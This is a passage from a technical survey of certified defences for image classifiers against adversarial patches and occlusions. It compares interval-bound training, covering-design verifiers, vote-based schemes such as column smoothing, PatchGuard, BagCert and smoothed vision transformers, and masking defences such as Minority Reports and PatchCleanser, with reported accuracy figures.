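Undefended networks kept 3.3% accuracy against 5 × 5 patches on MNIST and 0.4% on CIFAR-10, so the gain in robustness is large. But a 5 × 5 patch covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, half the share that Wu and colleagues' rectangles covered. The loss of clean accuracy is also severe, since the large network reaches about 89% with ordinary training.

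Sampling positions improved certified accuracy only because it made training larger networks practical. On the small CIFAR-10 networks with 5 × 5 patches, training on all positions gave an average certified accuracy of 22.0%, compared with 18.6% for ten random positions and 6.1% for one. The large network, trained on 20 random positions in 15 hours, did better than any small one. Choosing the positions with a second network helped on MNIST but made little difference on CIFAR-10.

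Chiang and colleagues also tested networks trained on square patches against other shapes. For shapes of about 25 pixels on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 30.3% for squares to 25.1% for the worst rectangle. On MNIST it fell from 59.7% to 50.9% for the worst rectangle, and to 32.4% for straight lines. Some of the rectangles covered slightly more pixels than the square.

They did not compare their networks with adversarially trained ones, because adversarial training on all positions required more computation than they had available. Their results therefore do not answer Wu and colleagues' question of whether certified networks would do as well in practice.

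### Why depth makes the bounds looser

A patch affects more of the network at each layer. With 3 × 3 convolutions applied at every pixel, a 5 × 5 patch can change neurons at 7 × 7 positions in the first layer, 9 × 9 in the second and 15 × 15 in the fifth. All these neurons depend on the same 75 colour values, but interval arithmetic treats them as if each could take its worst value independently. A convolutional neuron whose inputs all lie inside the patch is particularly hard to bound, because its input intervals are about 16 times as wide as those for an L-infinity radius of 8/255.

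*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) calls a ReLU "unstable" if its input range includes both negative and positive values. Wide intervals make more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU loosens the bounds further.

Training can counteract some of this. When training covered all patch positions, certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10 was 18.8% for the fully connected network, 22.3% with two convolutional layers and 25.0% with four. The extra layers helped at these depths, presumably because training kept the intervals narrow. However, these networks are shallow by ImageNet standards, and Chiang and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

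For ImageNet, training a deep network whose interval bounds stay tight, without losing most of its clean accuracy, is harder than checking every rectangle position once the network is trained. An interval bound takes about as much computation as two ordinary runs, so checking every position of a 70 × 70 rectangle would take the equivalent of about 48,000 runs, half as many as randomized smoothing uses.

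### Bounding several positions together

A verifier could save time by covering several rectangle positions with one bound, but the bound then has to hold for more images. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a linear verifier certifies a set of images in one pass, using the same linear bounds throughout, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. Twenty-five 7 × 7 squares can cover a whole 32 × 32 image, and averaging the 25 altered images can move every pixel 1/25 of the way towards black or white. A mid-grey pixel then moves by about 5/255 and a black one by up to 10/255. A single linear certificate for all positions would therefore have to prove robustness to noise over the whole image, at about the strength of the usual L-infinity attacks.

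Grouping neighbouring positions takes less computation. Chiang and colleagues trained on merged intervals, in which each first-layer neuron's interval spans its values for a block of adjacent positions. With 5 × 5 patches on MNIST, merging blocks of four positions lowered certified accuracy from 59.7% to 54.2% and cut training time from 16.3 to 11.6 hours. Merging blocks of 16 lowered certified accuracy to 38.3% and saved little more time.

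A verifier can also group positions by certifying larger rectangles. A certificate for a 9 × 9 rectangle with arbitrary content covers the nine 7 × 7 rectangles inside it, so 81 of these certificates can cover all 676 positions of a 7 × 7 rectangle on a CIFAR-10 image. The verifier needs to split a larger rectangle into smaller ones only where it fails to certify it.

Verifiers for scattered pixels use the same idea. On an MNIST image there are about 80 million ways to choose three pixels. Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen presented in 2023, avoids checking them individually by using covering designs, which are collections of larger pixel sets, or blocks, that together contain every possible triple. A block of 50 pixels contains 19,600 triples, so about 4,100 blocks might be enough in the ideal case. Calzone works as follows:

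1. It estimates from samples which block size will need the least total time, since larger blocks cover more triples but are harder to certify.
2. It gives each block to an ordinary L-infinity verifier, with all the block's pixels free to take any value.
3. If a block fails, it covers that block with smaller ones and tries again.
4. If a block with only three pixels fails, it calls a complete verifier.

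*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) introduces CoVerD, which allows blocks of different sizes. CoVerD predicts the distribution of block sizes in each candidate covering and builds only the most promising one. This lets it verify harder cases than Calzone can. *FocusBranch* (2026) describes an upgrade to CoVerD that bounds each block over at most the permitted number of changed pixels, instead of letting every pixel in the block change at once. The *FocusBranch* method itself divides the problem into cases by adding one pixel at a time to a set.

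A certificate against any four changed pixels also covers every 2 × 2 rectangle, but covering every 7 × 7 rectangle this way would require a certificate against 49 changed pixels anywhere in the image.

Chiang and colleagues bound scattered changes with a single interval pass. If an attacker can change $k$ greyscale pixels, the value of a first-layer neuron can change by at most the sum of its $k$ largest absolute weights. A fully connected MNIST network trained on this bound had a certified accuracy of 86.8% for $k = 10$, and the certificates also cover every 3 × 3 rectangle. The bound is looser for convolutional networks because it can use a different choice of pixels for each neuron. A 3 × 3 kernel covers only nine pixels, so with $k = 10$ the bound lets all of every neuron's inputs change, as if the attacker could change the whole image. Even with 11 × 11 kernels, certified accuracy on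 CIFAR-10 for $k = 10$ was 13.8%, compared with 25.6% for a fully connected network.

### Reusing proofs between positions

Two neighbouring rectangles may affect the later layers in much the same way, so a proof for one can sometimes also cover the other. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues developed this idea in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021). Their verifier first finds a large box of neuron values at some layer $k$, called a template, and proves that every point in it leads to the correct label. For each new rectangle position, it propagates bounds only as far as layer $k$. If the resulting box lies inside the template, the proof for that position is complete.

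They report that up to 95% of cases matched a template, in tests with patches and geometric changes. But even a matching case still needs bounds for the first $k$ layers. If a network has $L$ equally expensive layers, a share $\rho$ of cases matches, and the cost of creating and checking templates is negligible, the speedup is

$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho\,(L-k)/L}.$$

For seven layers and a 95% match rate, this gives a speedup of 3.1 with a template at the second layer, but only 1.4 with one at the fifth. According to Das and colleagues, the largest reduction Fischer and colleagues achieved was a factor of 2.9.

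Das and colleagues examined when templates fail. A template has to include every ReLU that is unstable in any case it covers, so if different positions make different ReLUs unstable, a template that covers all the positions is probably too wide to certify. In networks with seven fully connected layers, matches were more common at later layers, where they save less time. Networks trained for certification generally had more matches than those with ordinary or adversarial training. The pattern was similar for 2 × 2 patches and scattered pixels.

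Their program, FastCert, tests 200 sample cases per image and uses templates only at layers where they seem likely to save time. They measured its speed on few-pixel problems from Calzone and CoVerD, with 750,000 cases per network. FastCert was at best 2.1 times as fast as verification without templates, on an MNIST network trained with Chiang and colleagues' method. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the older practice of always using one template at each of two fixed layers. Where templates didn't help, the older practice slowed verification by about 10%, and FastCert slowed it by 1.6%. Savings of this size help when there are hundreds of positions to check, but templates cannot tighten a loose bound, because a template requires a successful proof first.

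### The missing semidefinite certificate

No one appears to have published a semidefinite certificate for rectangular occlusions. The relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues can handle one position of the rectangle at a time, so the direct approach would be to solve a separate problem for each position. Even at the speed of Dathathri and colleagues' memory-efficient solver, this could take six days for one MNIST image with 5 × 5 rectangles on a fully connected network, and 85 days for one CIFAR-10 image with 7 × 7 rectangles on a convolutional network. Leaving the pixels outside the rectangle out of the matrix, since they are constant, would save some time, but on a convolutional network most of the matrix concerns neurons rather than pixels.

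A single semidefinite program could also describe all positions together. Let $\delta_j$ be the change to value $j$. For a 7 × 7 rectangle, the conditions are

$$\delta_j \delta_k = 0 \quad \text{whenever } j \text{ and } k \text{ lie more than six rows or columns apart.}$$

The changed pixels then span at most seven rows and seven columns, so they fit inside one rectangle. The conditions describe the union of boxes exactly and involve only pairwise products, which a semidefinite relaxation can represent. A linear relaxation without these products must allow averages of different attacks, such as faint noise over the whole image. The semidefinite matrix could still contain such an average, but it would also record that distant pixels never change together.

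The difficulty is again the size of the problem, since a CIFAR-10 image has about 4.1 million such conditions in addition to those for the neurons. It is also unclear how tight the bound would be after several layers.

### Rectangles between pixels

A sticker in a photo need not line up with the pixel grid, so *OccRob* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) allows real-valued positions. It adds a small network to the front of the classifier, which takes the rectangle's position as input and produces the altered image. A complete verifier, in this case Marabou, can then treat the combined network like any other.

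Let $(a, b)$ be the row and column of the rectangle's top-left pixel, and let it cover $w$ rows and $h$ columns. For row $i$, the first two layers compute

$$R_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(a - i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(i + 1 - a - w)\big).$$

This is 1 if the rectangle fully spans the row, 0 if it misses it, and a fraction at its edges. The same formula with $b$ and $h$ gives $C_j$ for column $j$. The third layer combines them into the share of each pixel that the rectangle covers, and the fourth layer mixes in the occlusion's colour $c$:

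$$s_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(R_i + C_j - 1), \qquad x'_{ij} = x_{ij} + s_{ij}\,(c - x_{ij}).$$

Guo and colleagues give an example with a black one-pixel occlusion on a 2 × 2 image whose rows are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.55, 0.72). At $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the row values are (1, 0) and the column values are (0, 1). Only the top-right pixel has $s = 1$, so the image becomes (0.4, 0) and (0.55, 0.72). If the occlusion moves half a pixel down, to $a = 1.5$, the row values become (0.5, 0.5). Both pixels in the right column lose half their brightness, and the image becomes (0.4, 0.3) and (0.55, 0.36).

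This interpolation can make a one-pixel occlusion disappear when the offset is diagonal. At $a = b = 1.5$, all the row and column values are 0.5, so every $s_{ij}$ is 0, although by area the occlusion should cover a quarter of each of the four pixels it overlaps. For larger rectangles, only the corner pixels are affected, but a certificate for this model does not automatically cover other kinds of interpolation.

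When the content can vary, OccRob lets each covered pixel change by up to $\varepsilon$. A half-covered pixel should change half as much as a fully covered one, so the change $\delta$ must be multiplied by the covered share $s$. Marabou cannot multiply two variables, so Guo and colleagues substitute $\mathrm{ReLU}(s + \delta - 1)$. The substitute is correct for fully covered pixels but too small for partly covered ones. With $s = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the product is 0.05 and the substitute is 0. For the limits they tested, up to 0.4, every change the substitute allows is already allowed at a whole-pixel position. If the program works as they describe, its certificates for variable content cover only whole-pixel positions.

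To speed up the search, OccRob divides the range of positions into smaller parts and tests the most likely wrong classes first. Guo and colleagues tested six fully connected networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLUs, and allowed 60 seconds per query. An image needs many queries, so its total time can be longer. These are some of the results for variable content, on a 600-ReLU network and the first 30 MNIST images:

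| Occlusion | Largest change per pixel | Robust images | Vulnerable images | Average time if robust | Average time if vulnerable | Queries that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.05 | 28 | 2 | 120 s | 12 s | 0% |
| 2 × 2 | 0.4 | 24 | 6 | 127 s | 50 s | 0% |
| 5 × 5 | 0.05 | 25 | 5 | 123 s | 49 s | 0% |
| 5 × 5 | 0.2 | 20 | 10 | 180 s | 53 s | 3.26% |
| 5 × 5 | 0.4 | 8 | 22 | 340 s | 97 s | 7.33% |

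On a traffic-sign network with 343 ReLUs, only two of 21 images were robust to 5 × 5 occlusions with changes of up to 0.4. Guo and colleagues list every image as robust or vulnerable, even in the rows with timeouts. That is justified only if each image with an unfinished query also had a counterexample from another query, but they do not say that this was the case.

For uniform occlusions of a fixed colour, the real-valued positions do matter. With 5 × 5 occlusions, OccRob took 113 seconds on average for the 600-ReLU MNIST network and 265 seconds for the largest one. A direct encoding took 803 seconds for the 600-ReLU network and timed out on the largest. Enumerating whole-pixel positions took Mohapatra and colleagues less than a second on networks with more neurons, so most of OccRob's time is spent on positions between whole pixels.

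### Which freedoms make verification hard

Guo and colleagues claim that verification is NP-complete even for uniform occlusions. In the appendix to *OccRob*, the size and colour of a uniform occlusion are constants, and only its real-valued position, given by $a$ and $b$, can vary. The claim is compatible with enumeration needing only one run per position, because real-valued positions cannot all be enumerated.

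The proof in that appendix does not establish that the occlusion problem is NP-complete. Guo and colleagues infer this because the problem is a special case of deciding whether a ReLU network can reach a given output, which is NP-complete. But a special case of a hard problem can be easy, as satisfiability is for formulas with one variable. A hardness proof has to translate a known hard problem into the occlusion problem.

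Such a translation seems possible for very deep networks. As a black rectangle slides over a white pixel, the pixel's value falls continuously from 1 to 0. A deep ReLU network can read the binary digits of this value one after another, so a single real number can encode any number of yes-or-no choices. If the current value is $t$, a steep ramp at 0.5 gives the digit $d$, and the next layer continues with $2t - d$. The digits can then serve as the true and false values in a 3-SAT formula. Sälzer and Lange's check excludes digits between 0 and 1. The original white pixel makes every digit 1, so one first checks that this is not already a solution. If the network changes its answer only when the digits satisfy the formula, finding a rectangle position that changes the answer means solving the formula.

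Real-valued positions make a uniform occlusion hard to certify against, in the theoretical sense, only if the network's depth can grow without limit. Two numbers give the position, so the $N$ neurons of the first layer divide the possible positions into at most about $N^2/2$ regions on which the layer is linear. Each later layer divides these regions further in the same way. For a fixed number of layers, the total number of regions is polynomial in the number of neurons, and a linear program can check each one.

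*Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Goyal and Dutta, 2026) considers occlusions at whole-pixel positions, in networks where every hidden neuron outputs 1 or −1 depending on the sign of its input. It proves that a uniform occlusion is easy to verify even if the attacker can choose any shade of grey. At a fixed position, the input to each first-layer neuron is a linear function of the shade $c$, so the neuron switches at most once. If two neurons have inputs $2c - 1$ and $4c - 1$, they switch at 0.5 and 0.25, and it is enough to test one shade in each of the three resulting intervals. Later layers receive only the outputs of the first, so they cannot add new switching points. A network with 500 first-layer neurons therefore needs at most 501 runs per position.

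Deep ReLU networks lack this property because their later layers can add switching points. The function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 0.5)$ rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. Applying it ten times in a row gives a zigzag with 1,024 straight pieces. The argument about binary digits then applies to the shade of grey as well as the position, so the favourable result for uniform occlusions depends on the type of network.

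For arbitrary content, Goyal and Dutta prove that the problem is NP-complete by letting each pixel stand for one variable in a logical formula. Their construction occludes the entire image, so the proof does not directly apply to small rectangles. Adding pixels that the network ignores easily extends the proof to rectangles that cover only a small share of the image, but the number of covered pixels still has to grow with the number of variables in the formula.

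If the rectangle covers a fixed number of pixels, the method for shades of grey extends to arbitrary content. The number of cases then grows as a power of the number of first-layer neurons, with the number of free values as the exponent. A uniform colour has three free values, so 500 neurons give up to about 21 million cases per position. A 7 × 7 rectangle with arbitrary content has 147 free values, which makes it infeasible to check every case.

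## Certificates from votes over partial views

Interval bounds become loose because a patch influences more of the network at each layer. The alternative is to design the classifier so that this influence can't spread. Such a classifier runs a network on many small parts of the image, one at a time, and returns the label with the most votes. A small rectangle overlaps only some of these partial views, so an attacker controls only those votes. If those votes can't overturn the winning label's lead, the image has a certificate. The proof only requires counting votes, so it needs no bounds on neurons. This method produced the first patch certificates on ImageNet.

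### Votes from random pixels

Voting over partial views began as a defence against L0 attacks, which can change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) keep $k$ randomly chosen pixels, blank out the rest and have a base classifier label what remains. They repeat this on thousands of copies of the image and return the most common label. To distinguish blank pixels from black ones, they store each grey value $v$ as the pair $(v, 1-v)$ and each blank as $(0, 0)$.

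Suppose an attacker changes $\rho$ of the image's $d$ pixels. A copy that keeps none of those pixels looks the same before and after the attack, so its label can't change. The probability that a copy keeps at least one of them is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{d-\rho}{k} \Big/ \binom{d}{k}.$$

The attack can therefore change a label's share of the votes by at most $\Delta$, so a label with a share above $0.5 + \Delta$ keeps its majority. For an MNIST image with 45 pixels kept and eight changed, $\Delta$ is about 0.38, so the label needs more than 88% of the votes. As with Gaussian smoothing, the share is estimated from samples. Levine and Feizi used 10,000 copies and allowed a 5% chance of failure.

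With 45 of 784 pixels visible, their MNIST classifier was still right on 96.7% of clean images, and at least half of the test images had certificates against changes to any eight pixels. For at least half of the test images, the certificates covered seven pixels on CIFAR-10, where clean accuracy was 78%, and 16 on ImageNet, where it was 61%. Lee and colleagues had filled the dropped pixels with random values instead of blanks, so the input to their network didn't show which pixels were real. Their certificates covered four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet.

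A 5 × 5 patch is also an L0 attack, on 25 pixels, but the method is poorly suited to it. With 45 pixels kept, $\Delta$ rises to 0.78 and no certificate is possible. With 20 kept, a certificate would require the label to get more than 98% of the votes. The method does not use the fact that the patched pixels are adjacent.

### Votes from columns

Levine and Feizi, in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), keep neighbouring pixels together so that each view is less likely to include part of the patch. On an 8 × 8 image with a 3 × 3 patch, four randomly scattered pixels include a patched one with probability 46%, compared with 25% for a 2 × 2 block at a random position.

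Their most successful version shows the base classifier a vertical strip $s$ pixels wide and as tall as the image. There is one strip for each starting column, and strips that run past the right edge continue at the left, so an image $w$ pixels wide has $w$ views. Let the patch cover columns $a$ to $a + m - 1$. A strip that starts at column $j$ covers columns $j$ to $j + s - 1$, so it overlaps the patch when

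$$a - s + 1 \;\leq\; j \;\leq\; a + m - 1.$$

This range contains $m + s - 1$ starting columns. In the worst case, each of those strips switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$, the image has a certificate when

$$n_c > \max_{c' \neq c} n_{c'} + 2(m + s - 1).$$

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 strips. With $s = 4$ and $m = 5$, a patch can change eight votes, so the winner needs a lead of more than 16. A vote of 25 to 7 is safe, because the worst attack leaves it at 17 to 15. A vote of 24 to 8 could end in a tie. (Levine and Feizi settle ties in favour of the class that comes first in a fixed list, so a lead of exactly 16 is enough if the winner comes before every rival that it leads by only 16.)

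The program can run the network on all 32 strips, so it counts the votes exactly and the certificate has no failure probability, which is why the method's name includes "derandomized". Exact counting also raises certified accuracy because there is no sampling error to allow for. On CIFAR-10, it gave 57.4%, compared with 50.4% for random sampling of strips. Levine and Feizi also let the base classifier abstain when a strip shows nothing useful. This made little difference on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST, where many strips are entirely black, it raised certified accuracy from 22.2% to 53.2%.

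On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, column votes had a certified accuracy of 57.6% and a clean accuracy of 83.8%. Chiang and colleagues' interval method had a certified accuracy of 30.3% and a clean accuracy of 47.8%, and took about six times as long to train. On MNIST, the interval method had the higher certified accuracy, 60.4% against 52.4%. On ImageNet, with 42 × 42 patches on 299 × 299 images, column votes had a certified accuracy of 13.9% and a clean accuracy of 44.6%.

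### Wide rectangles and several patches

The vote condition depends on the patch's width, not its height, so a certificate for a 5 × 5 patch also covers a rectangle five pixels wide and 32 tall, which hides 16% of a CIFAR-10 image. Wider rectangles require a larger lead. A rectangle 12 pixels wide and two tall touches 15 of the 32 strips, so the winning class would need a lead of more than 30. One that is 24 wide and one tall touches 27 strips and would require a lead of more than 54, which is impossible with only 32 strips.

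Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, found that the certified accuracy of column votes fell almost to zero for both shapes, although each covers only 24 pixels. They don't count column voting as a general defence, because an attacker has no reason to prefer squares. This objection seems right for the set of all rectangles with a given area, but it doesn't apply if the attacker's rectangle has a known maximum width.

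Square blocks treat width and height alike. An $m \times m$ patch touches $(m + s - 1)^2$ of the $s \times s$ blocks. With 12 × 12 blocks, a 5 × 5 patch touches 256 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 views, or a quarter, the same fraction as with columns four pixels wide. Levine and Feizi found blocks only slightly less effective than columns on CIFAR-10, but blocks require 1,024 runs of the network per image instead of 32.

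Two 5 × 5 patches can touch 16 strips, so the winner would need a lead of more than 32 votes, which is impossible with only 32 votes. A defence based on these strips could certify against several stickers, as in the stop-sign attack, only if the stickers were very small or close together.

### Many views from one run

A network can also produce all the votes in a single run if each of its final features has a small receptive field, the part of the image that the feature depends on. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, has receptive fields of 483 × 483 pixels, larger than a whole ImageNet input, so a patch anywhere can affect most features. BagNet is a variant that replaces many of the 3 × 3 convolutions with 1 × 1 convolutions, which use only a single position. According to *DetectorGuard* (2021), BagNet's designers wanted a network whose predictions are easier to interpret, and built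 versions with receptive fields 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. The 17-pixel version is about as accurate as AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, when any of the top five labels counts as correct.

If the patch is $p$ pixels wide, the receptive fields are $r$ pixels wide and the features are $t$ pixels apart, the patch affects at most $\lceil (p + r - 1)/t \rceil$ features along each axis. With a 32-pixel patch, 17-pixel fields and features eight pixels apart, this bound is six, so the patch affects at most 36 of the 676 features on a 224 × 224 image.

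Those 36 can still decide the result, because a network normally averages the scores from all regions and nothing limits how large one score can be. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet with patches covering 3% of the image. The share of features that favoured a wrong class rose from 60% to 84%, but the final answer was wrong on 99.9% of the images, because the patches had created a few very large scores for the wrong class. If nine regions each give the correct class one point and a tenth gives another class 100, the other class has the higher average.

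Clipped BagNet, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, limits every local score before averaging, so a corrupted region can change the average by only a bounded amount. PatchGuard instead tries to remove the corrupted features' influence. For each class, it takes a window as large as the area a patch can affect and finds the position where the features inside give that class the most support. It then deletes that support and adds up the rest.

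For a wrong class, let $t$ be the support outside the patched window and $e$ the support that the attacker creates inside it. PatchGuard deletes the window with the most support for that class, $e'$, and $e' \geq e$ because the patched window was one of the candidates. The remaining support is $t + e - e' \leq t$, so the attacker can't raise any wrong class above its support outside the patched window. For the correct class, the attacker does best by erasing all support inside the patched window, and PatchGuard then deletes the window with the most remaining support. The image has a certificate if the correct class still wins for every position of the patch.

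Suppose ten regions in a row each give the correct class 0.6 and a rival 0.4, and a patch can corrupt two neighbouring regions. If scores are clipped to between 0 and 1, the correct class keeps 4.8 but the rival can reach 3.2 + 2 = 5.2, so the prediction can't be certified. Under PatchGuard, the correct class keeps at least 4.8 − 1.2 = 3.6 and the rival has at most 3.2, so the prediction is certified.

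Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert turns each local score into 0 or 1 with a step function and trains the network directly for a large lead, using a smooth curve in place of the step to compute gradients. It also replaces Levine and Feizi's vote condition with a tighter one that examines each patch position separately. Suppose 24 of 32 strips vote for "cat", every fourth strip votes for "dog", and a patch touches eight neighbouring strips. The older condition fails because it allows for all eight being cat votes, and switching them would tie the vote at 16 to 16. The tighter condition holds because any eight neighbouring strips include two that already vote for "dog", so an attacker can switch only six and "cat" still wins 18 to 14. On real images, the tighter condition added about three percentage points of certified accuracy without any change to the network.

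The table compares the designs, with figures in per cent. The patches are 5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR-10 and cover about 2% of the image on ImageNet. The figures for clipped BagNet come from Xiang and colleagues, and the others come from each method's own developers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified | ImageNet clean | ImageNet certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 47.8 | 30.3 | – | – |
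| Clipped BagNet | 84.2 | 9.3 | 49.5 | 7.1 |
| Column votes | 83.8 | 57.6 | 44.6 | 13.9 |
| PatchGuard with BagNet | 83.9 | 47.3 | 54.6 | 26.0 |
| PatchGuard with columns | 84.6 | 57.7 | 43.6 | 15.7 |
| BagCert | 86 | 60 | – | 22.9 |

PatchGuard's deletion step helps BagNet a lot, but adds almost nothing to column votes on CIFAR-10, where each vote is already limited. It also restricts the ImageNet certificates to patches no larger than the deleted window allows for, so a network set up for 2% patches has zero certified accuracy against larger ones. BagCert doesn't have this problem, since one network gives useful certificates for patches up to 10 × 10 on CIFAR-10. It also kept at least 40% certified accuracy for 24-pixel rectangles of every shape tested, and took 43 seconds to certify all 10,000 test images.

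### Why vision transformers suit partial views

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, usually 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then combine information from all the tokens. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) identifies two advantages of this design for column votes. First, a transformer can connect all the visible tokens in its first layer, while a convolutional network needs many layers to connect distant pixels. Second, the blank tokens can be left out, whereas a convolutional network has to process the blank part of each view. Each remaining token includes its position, so the network can still use the strip's location in the image.

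On a 224 × 224 image, a strip 19 pixels wide touches only two or three of the 14 columns of tokens, and the program drops the others. A further saving comes from using every tenth strip instead of all 224. These are the results for 32 × 32 patches on ImageNet:

| Network | Strip width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
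| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth strip | 19 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |
| ResNet-50, no defence | – | 76.1% | – | 0.67 |
| ViT-B, no defence | – | 81.8% | – | 0.95 |

ViT-S is about the same size as ResNet-50, so the first two rows are a fair comparison of the two architectures. The transformer gains 13 points of certified accuracy and is more than ten times as fast. The larger ViT-B, using every tenth strip, takes about five times as long as an undefended ResNet-50, which is fast enough for many uses.

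Salman and colleagues also report 90.8% clean and 67.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the comparison with earlier work is uncertain. They label the patches 4 × 4, while the earlier results in the same column match those that Xiang and colleagues give for patches covering 2.4% of the pixels, the size of a 5 × 5 patch. Either the label is wrong or the older methods were tested on larger patches. The networks were also pretrained on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 with the same pretraining reached 86.4% clean and 59.0% certified accuracy, so the transformer seems to account for most of the improvement.

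### Refinements since 2021

Later work has mostly refined the counting or applied it to other tasks. The survey *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023) credits Yatsura and colleagues with the first certified patch defence for segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel in an image.

In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) aimed to prove that the correct label stays on a list of $k$ suggestions, such as the results of a shop's search by photograph. Earlier certificates compared the correct label with each rival separately, which in effect let the attacker give the same votes to several rivals. In their example, 17 views give nine votes to "panda" and four each to "dog" and "cat", and a patch touches three of the panda views, which leaves panda with six votes. Either rival could reach seven, so separate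 comparisons guarantee panda only a place in the top three. But bringing both rivals level with panda would take four extra votes, two for each, and the attacker has only three, so panda stays in the top two.

CostCert computes the smallest number of votes needed to push the correct label off the top-$k$ list and compares it with the number the attacker controls. On ImageNet with 96 × 96 patches, it had a certified accuracy of up to 57.3%, while PatchGuard's was zero. That figure must be for a list of more than one label, because a patch that wide touches 114 of the 224 strips, so an attacker controls most of the votes and could always put a wrong label first. For $k = 1$, only one rival has to overtake the correct label, and the calculation reduces to checking each patch position as BagCert does, so CostCert leaves ordinary certified accuracy roughly unchanged.

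The basic method has changed little. In Zhou and colleagues' 2026 experiments for *MRCert*, their state-of-the-art comparison for this kind of defence still uses votes over 19-pixel columns, with a vision transformer as the base classifier.

### Do narrow views lose the object's shape?

A classifier that sees only narrow strips of an image can recognise fur or a wheel, but it may miss how the parts fit together, and voting can't restore this information. Suppose two classes differ only in whether the left and right halves of the image match, and each half on its own is equally common in both classes. A strip that lies within one half then carries no information about the class, so adding up votes from such strips does no better than guessing.

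Partial views harm classification much less on natural images than in this example, but they still lower clean accuracy. On ImageNet, column votes lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy by 25 points. ViT-B lost 12.5 points with 19-pixel strips and 8.6 with 37-pixel strips, which is consistent with narrow strips missing some of the shape. ViT-B without the defence is a fairer baseline than an ordinary ResNet-50, which Salman and colleagues stress is only three points above their best clean accuracy. The loss therefore depends heavily on the network, and much of the early loss came from convolutional networks that handled mostly blank images badly.

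ViT-B with 37-pixel strips labels 73.2% of clean images correctly but certifies only 38.2%. A 32 × 32 patch touches 68 of its 224 strips, so the winning class needs a lead of more than 136 votes. If only two classes receive votes, the winner needs at least 181. Many strips probably show little but background, so a correct majority can still fall short of that number. Wider strips show more of the object, but a patch also touches more of them. Increasing the width from 19 to 37 pixels raised clean accuracy by four points but did not raise certified accuracy, because these two effects cancelled almost exactly.

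## Certificates from masking the image

Voting defences show the network one narrow part of the image at a time, whereas masking defences blank out one region and leave the rest visible. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the program tries masks in many positions, chosen so that every permitted patch is completely covered by at least one of them. That mask hides all the attacker's pixels, so the network gives the same label as it would for the clean image under the same mask. Any network that classifies images accurately with a region missing can be used, so clean accuracy can stay high. The difficulty is telling the unaffected label from those produced under the other masks, which the attacker may control.

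### Detecting an attack without recovering the label

In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) slid a 7 × 7 mask over a 28 × 28 MNIST image one pixel at a time and classified the image at each position, which gave a 22 × 22 grid of predictions. The mask is two pixels wider and taller than the 5 × 5 patch it is meant to hide, so it hides the patch completely at nine neighbouring positions, which form a 3 × 3 block of the grid. Each 3 × 3 block casts a vote for a class if its nine predictions agree, and otherwise casts no vote. If two classes receive votes, the program raises an alarm and returns no label.

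Suppose every block votes "7" on the clean image. Wherever the patch goes, one block is unaffected and still votes "7". If the attacker makes another block vote "1", the alarm goes off; otherwise the program returns "7". Under this guarantee, called certified detection, the attacker can't cause a wrong label unnoticed but can always stop the program from returning a label, which is a serious weakness in a car with no human driver to take over.

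The full version averages the network's confidence over each block, ignoring the lowest of the nine values, and records a vote if the average passes a threshold. A high threshold causes few false alarms but makes more blocks abstain, and a single abstention prevents a certificate. With false alarms counted as errors, three thresholds gave clean accuracies of 92.4%, 90.6% and 78.8% on CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, and certified accuracies of 43.8%, 62.1% and 77.6% respectively. McCoyd and colleagues compare these figures with the 30.3% from interval bounds, but interval bounds guarantee the label itself.

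The proof also seems to have a gap at the edges of the image. If the masks stay inside the image, as the 22 × 22 grid implies, only one mask hides a patch in the corner, instead of nine. Every block is then affected, and an attacker who controls the other predictions could change the label without raising an alarm. This applies to 176 of the 576 patch positions on an MNIST image. Letting the masks extend two pixels past the edge would close the gap.

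### PatchCleanser's two rounds

Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, used masks to recover the label. Their masks have to form a covering set, in which at least one mask hides the whole patch wherever it is. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch $p$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions per axis, they choose the step $s$ between masks and the mask width $m$ as

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - p + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = p + s - 1.$$

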